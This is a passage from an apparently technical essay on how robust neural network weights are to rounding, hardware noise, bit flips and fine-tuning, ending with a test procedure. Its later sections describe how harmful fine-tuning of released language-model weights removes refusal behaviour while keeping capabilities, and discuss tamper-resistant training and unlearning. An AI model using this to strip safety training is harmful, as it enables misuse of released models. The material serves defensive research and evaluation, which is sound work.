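Rounding is the easiest case. On a grid with spacing s, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, the vector of D weights moves a Euclidean distance of about s√(D/12). Suppose the 36.5 million weights of the WideResNet lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Rounding them to 8 bits (256 levels) then moves the vector by about 1.4, and rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) moves it by about 23. Both distances are far larger than a SAM radius of 0.1.

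Rounding errors may still do less damage than SAM's adversary, because they aren't chosen to lie along the sharpest direction. In the earlier estimate, random noise needed a length of about 85 to raise the loss as much as a SAM step of 0.1. If rounding errors behave like such noise, 8-bit rounding raises the loss by 0.03% of the increase from that SAM step, and 4-bit rounding by 7%.

A box in which every weight may move by s/2 contains the rounded network, but it also contains much worse ones. At 8 bits, the corners of the box are about 2.4 from the centre. If the sharpest direction pointed towards a corner, the loss there would rise about 560 times as much as under the SAM step. Training against the whole box would protect against networks that rounding almost never produces. Rounding is usually a fixed procedure, so a developer can apply it and measure the result.

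Hardware faults are harder to predict. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) notes that robust weights can make specialised chips more energy-efficient. If a chip adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each of D weights, nearly all the resulting weight changes have a length close to σ√D, and again few point in a sharp direction. Training with random weight noise resembles this chip noise more closely than SAM does.

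A flipped bit is different because it changes one weight a lot. In the 8-bit WideResNet, flipping the most significant bit moves a weight by about 0.1, which uses up SAM's entire radius. Most devices might have no such fault and a few might have many. Suppose the weights move by a distance of 1 on one device in 100 and stay the same on the rest. The distribution of networks in use is then at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 from the original at order 1, 0.1 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. A finite order describes rare, large faults well, but it brings back the problem of infinite worst-case losses, which was the reason to prefer order infinity for training. Limiting the range of each stored weight would remove that problem.

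### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that depend on the new data, so neither random noise nor a worst-case change describes it well. Chen and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and also tested fine-tuning changes in Qwen. They scaled the directions to a common length, moved the weights along each one by increasing amounts, and scored the model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

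As the weights moved in a random direction, the scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. Larger models had wider basins, and the width also varied by ability. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for safety was as wide as the one for general language ability, but coding was among the abilities with narrower basins. In Mistral, the basin for safety was much narrower than the one for general language ability. A developer who tests only general knowledge could therefore miss a loss of safety or coding ability.

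They also tested how common such directions are. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Across 7 billion weights, this noise moves the weight vector a distance of about 840. If 44 random directions in a row pass, that is enough for 99% confidence, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01.

But someone who chooses the direction can search the remaining 10%. Every ability collapsed at the smallest step Chen and colleagues plotted along the worst directions they found by gradient search. The plots therefore show that the models are fragile, but not how large a change they can withstand. A useful test would try smaller steps until the score recovers.

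The fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes:

- Qwen's developers had produced a second version of the model by further training on similar data. Along the line from the original to this version, safety held up about as well as along a random direction.
- After one epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions that differs from Qwen's original data, the stable region was narrower.
- After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact.

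The abstract describes harmful fine-tuning as moving in nearly worst-case directions and rapidly degrading the model's capabilities. Only the safety score fits that description. A loss of safety alone is more worrying for a defender than a general collapse, because the tampered model remains useful.

Fine-tuning can also do substantial accidental damage to a model's safety. In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. (Chen and colleagues cite the GPT-3.5 figures but attribute them to Llama-2-7B.) Anyone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards.

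Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a model can become much less confident without its score changing. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on answer probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and had no sharp-edged basin. Negative log-likelihood would therefore reveal damage earlier than accuracy.

#### From random tolerance to a guarantee

Chen and colleagues argue that a wide basin also limits the damage from any fine-tuning, harmful or not. They prove this for a smoothed model. Smoothing helps because a small shift in the weights barely changes the cloud of noisy networks around them. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, under Gaussian weight noise of standard deviation σ. After a shift of length d, the average score is still at least

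$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The worst case is a score that drops from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, so only the movement towards that boundary matters.

With p = 0.999 and σ = 0.01, the guaranteed score is 0.98 after a shift of length 0.01, 0.54 after 0.03 and 0.03 after 0.05. So tolerating random changes of length 840 guarantees almost nothing against a deliberately chosen change of length 0.05. Fine-tuning that moves each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 produces a change of length 0.84. A basin ten times as wide would extend the guarantee tenfold, which would still not cover that change.

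Wider basins may still be useful. Chen and colleagues report that training for robustness to Gaussian weight noise reduces forgetting during later fine-tuning, and that basins are easy to enlarge during pretraining. This supports using random weight noise to preserve abilities during ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence that those abilities would survive someone trying to remove them.

### Tampering with released weights

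Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who tamper with them are limited by time, data or computing power, not by how far they can move the weights. They can also remove any smoothing that a guarantee relies on. A small ball around the published weights is therefore the wrong ambiguity set, even if the refusal loss (the penalty for answering harmful requests) is flat inside it. For example, a refusal that survives every shift of length 0.1 may disappear at 0.15, and two shifts of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 0.2.

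A better-matched defence would let the training adversary carry out whole fine-tuning runs. If T_a(θ) is the network that run a produces from θ, and 𝒜 is the set of runs that the defender simulates, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{L_{\text{use}}(\theta)+\beta\max_{a\in\mathcal A}L_{\text{refuse}}\big(T_a(\theta)\big)\Big\}$$

L_use measures ordinary usefulness, L_refuse is the refusal loss, and β sets the balance between them. SAM corresponds to runs of one short move. Longer runs are more realistic but require much more computation per training step, because each candidate run needs many gradients.

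Such a defence can overfit, so it may resist the simulated runs but fail against one with different data, a different learning rate or a few more steps. A defender should therefore keep some kinds of run out of training and test on those, ideally with an independent team choosing them. The defender should report how much training it takes to push the rate of harmful responses past a fixed limit, for both the defended model and an undefended one. A single pass or fail after a set amount of training would not reveal that a defence merely doubles the training needed from a very small amount.

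The same applies to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The natural comparison is a model that never saw the material. If the treated model relearns the material much faster than that model learns it, the knowledge was probably still there in some form.

### A test procedure

A developer who has trained a network, posterior or ensemble against a weight adversary can test it as follows:

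1. Train the new method and an ordinary baseline with the same computing time and at least three random seeds each. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) averages its flatness and robustness results over three independently trained models in all but one experiment.
2. Measure accuracy, NLL and ECE on clean test data, before and after temperature scaling. Repeat this for each type of corruption likely in use, since an average can hide opposite effects.
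3. Add random noise to the weights at several sizes, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of each layer's length. Scaling the noise to each layer prevents a simple rescaling of the weights from changing the result.
4. Search for the worst weight change at the same sizes, using several gradient steps and several starting points. Add smaller sizes if the model has already collapsed at 0.1%.
5. Apply the changes that will really happen, such as the planned rounding, the chip's measured noise or fine-tuning on typical customer data. Record the length of each change as well as its effect.
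6. For a language model, repeat the safety tests after every change in step 5, along with the tests of general ability.

The number of random draws needed in step 3 depends on the claim. As above, 44 passes in a row support the claim that 90% of random changes are harmless, and a claim of 99% requires 459. Neither number applies to changes that someone has chosen.

The search in step 4 finds only a lower limit on the true worst case, so a weak search, such as a single uphill step, can make a model look more robust than it is. If the test combines changed weights with attacked inputs, the attack has to be rerun from scratch for every changed network. Wu and colleagues warn that reusing attacks generated for the original network severely underestimates the loss.

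The test should also use the same kind of adversary as training. Bai and colleagues point out that papers on distributional robustness over data have trained against a budget shared across images, then tested with attacks that give every image the same limit. The equivalent mistake for weights would be to train an ensemble against an order-2 adversary and then perturb every member equally. The order-2 adversary would concentrate its budget on the sharpest member, so the test would miss the failure that training was meant to prevent.

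The more seeds the developer runs, the smaller the difference they can trust. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs and each method has three runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.16 points. A gain of 0.23 points, as in the corrupted-image test, would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With ten runs each, the standard error would be 0.09 points and the same gain would be fairly convincing.
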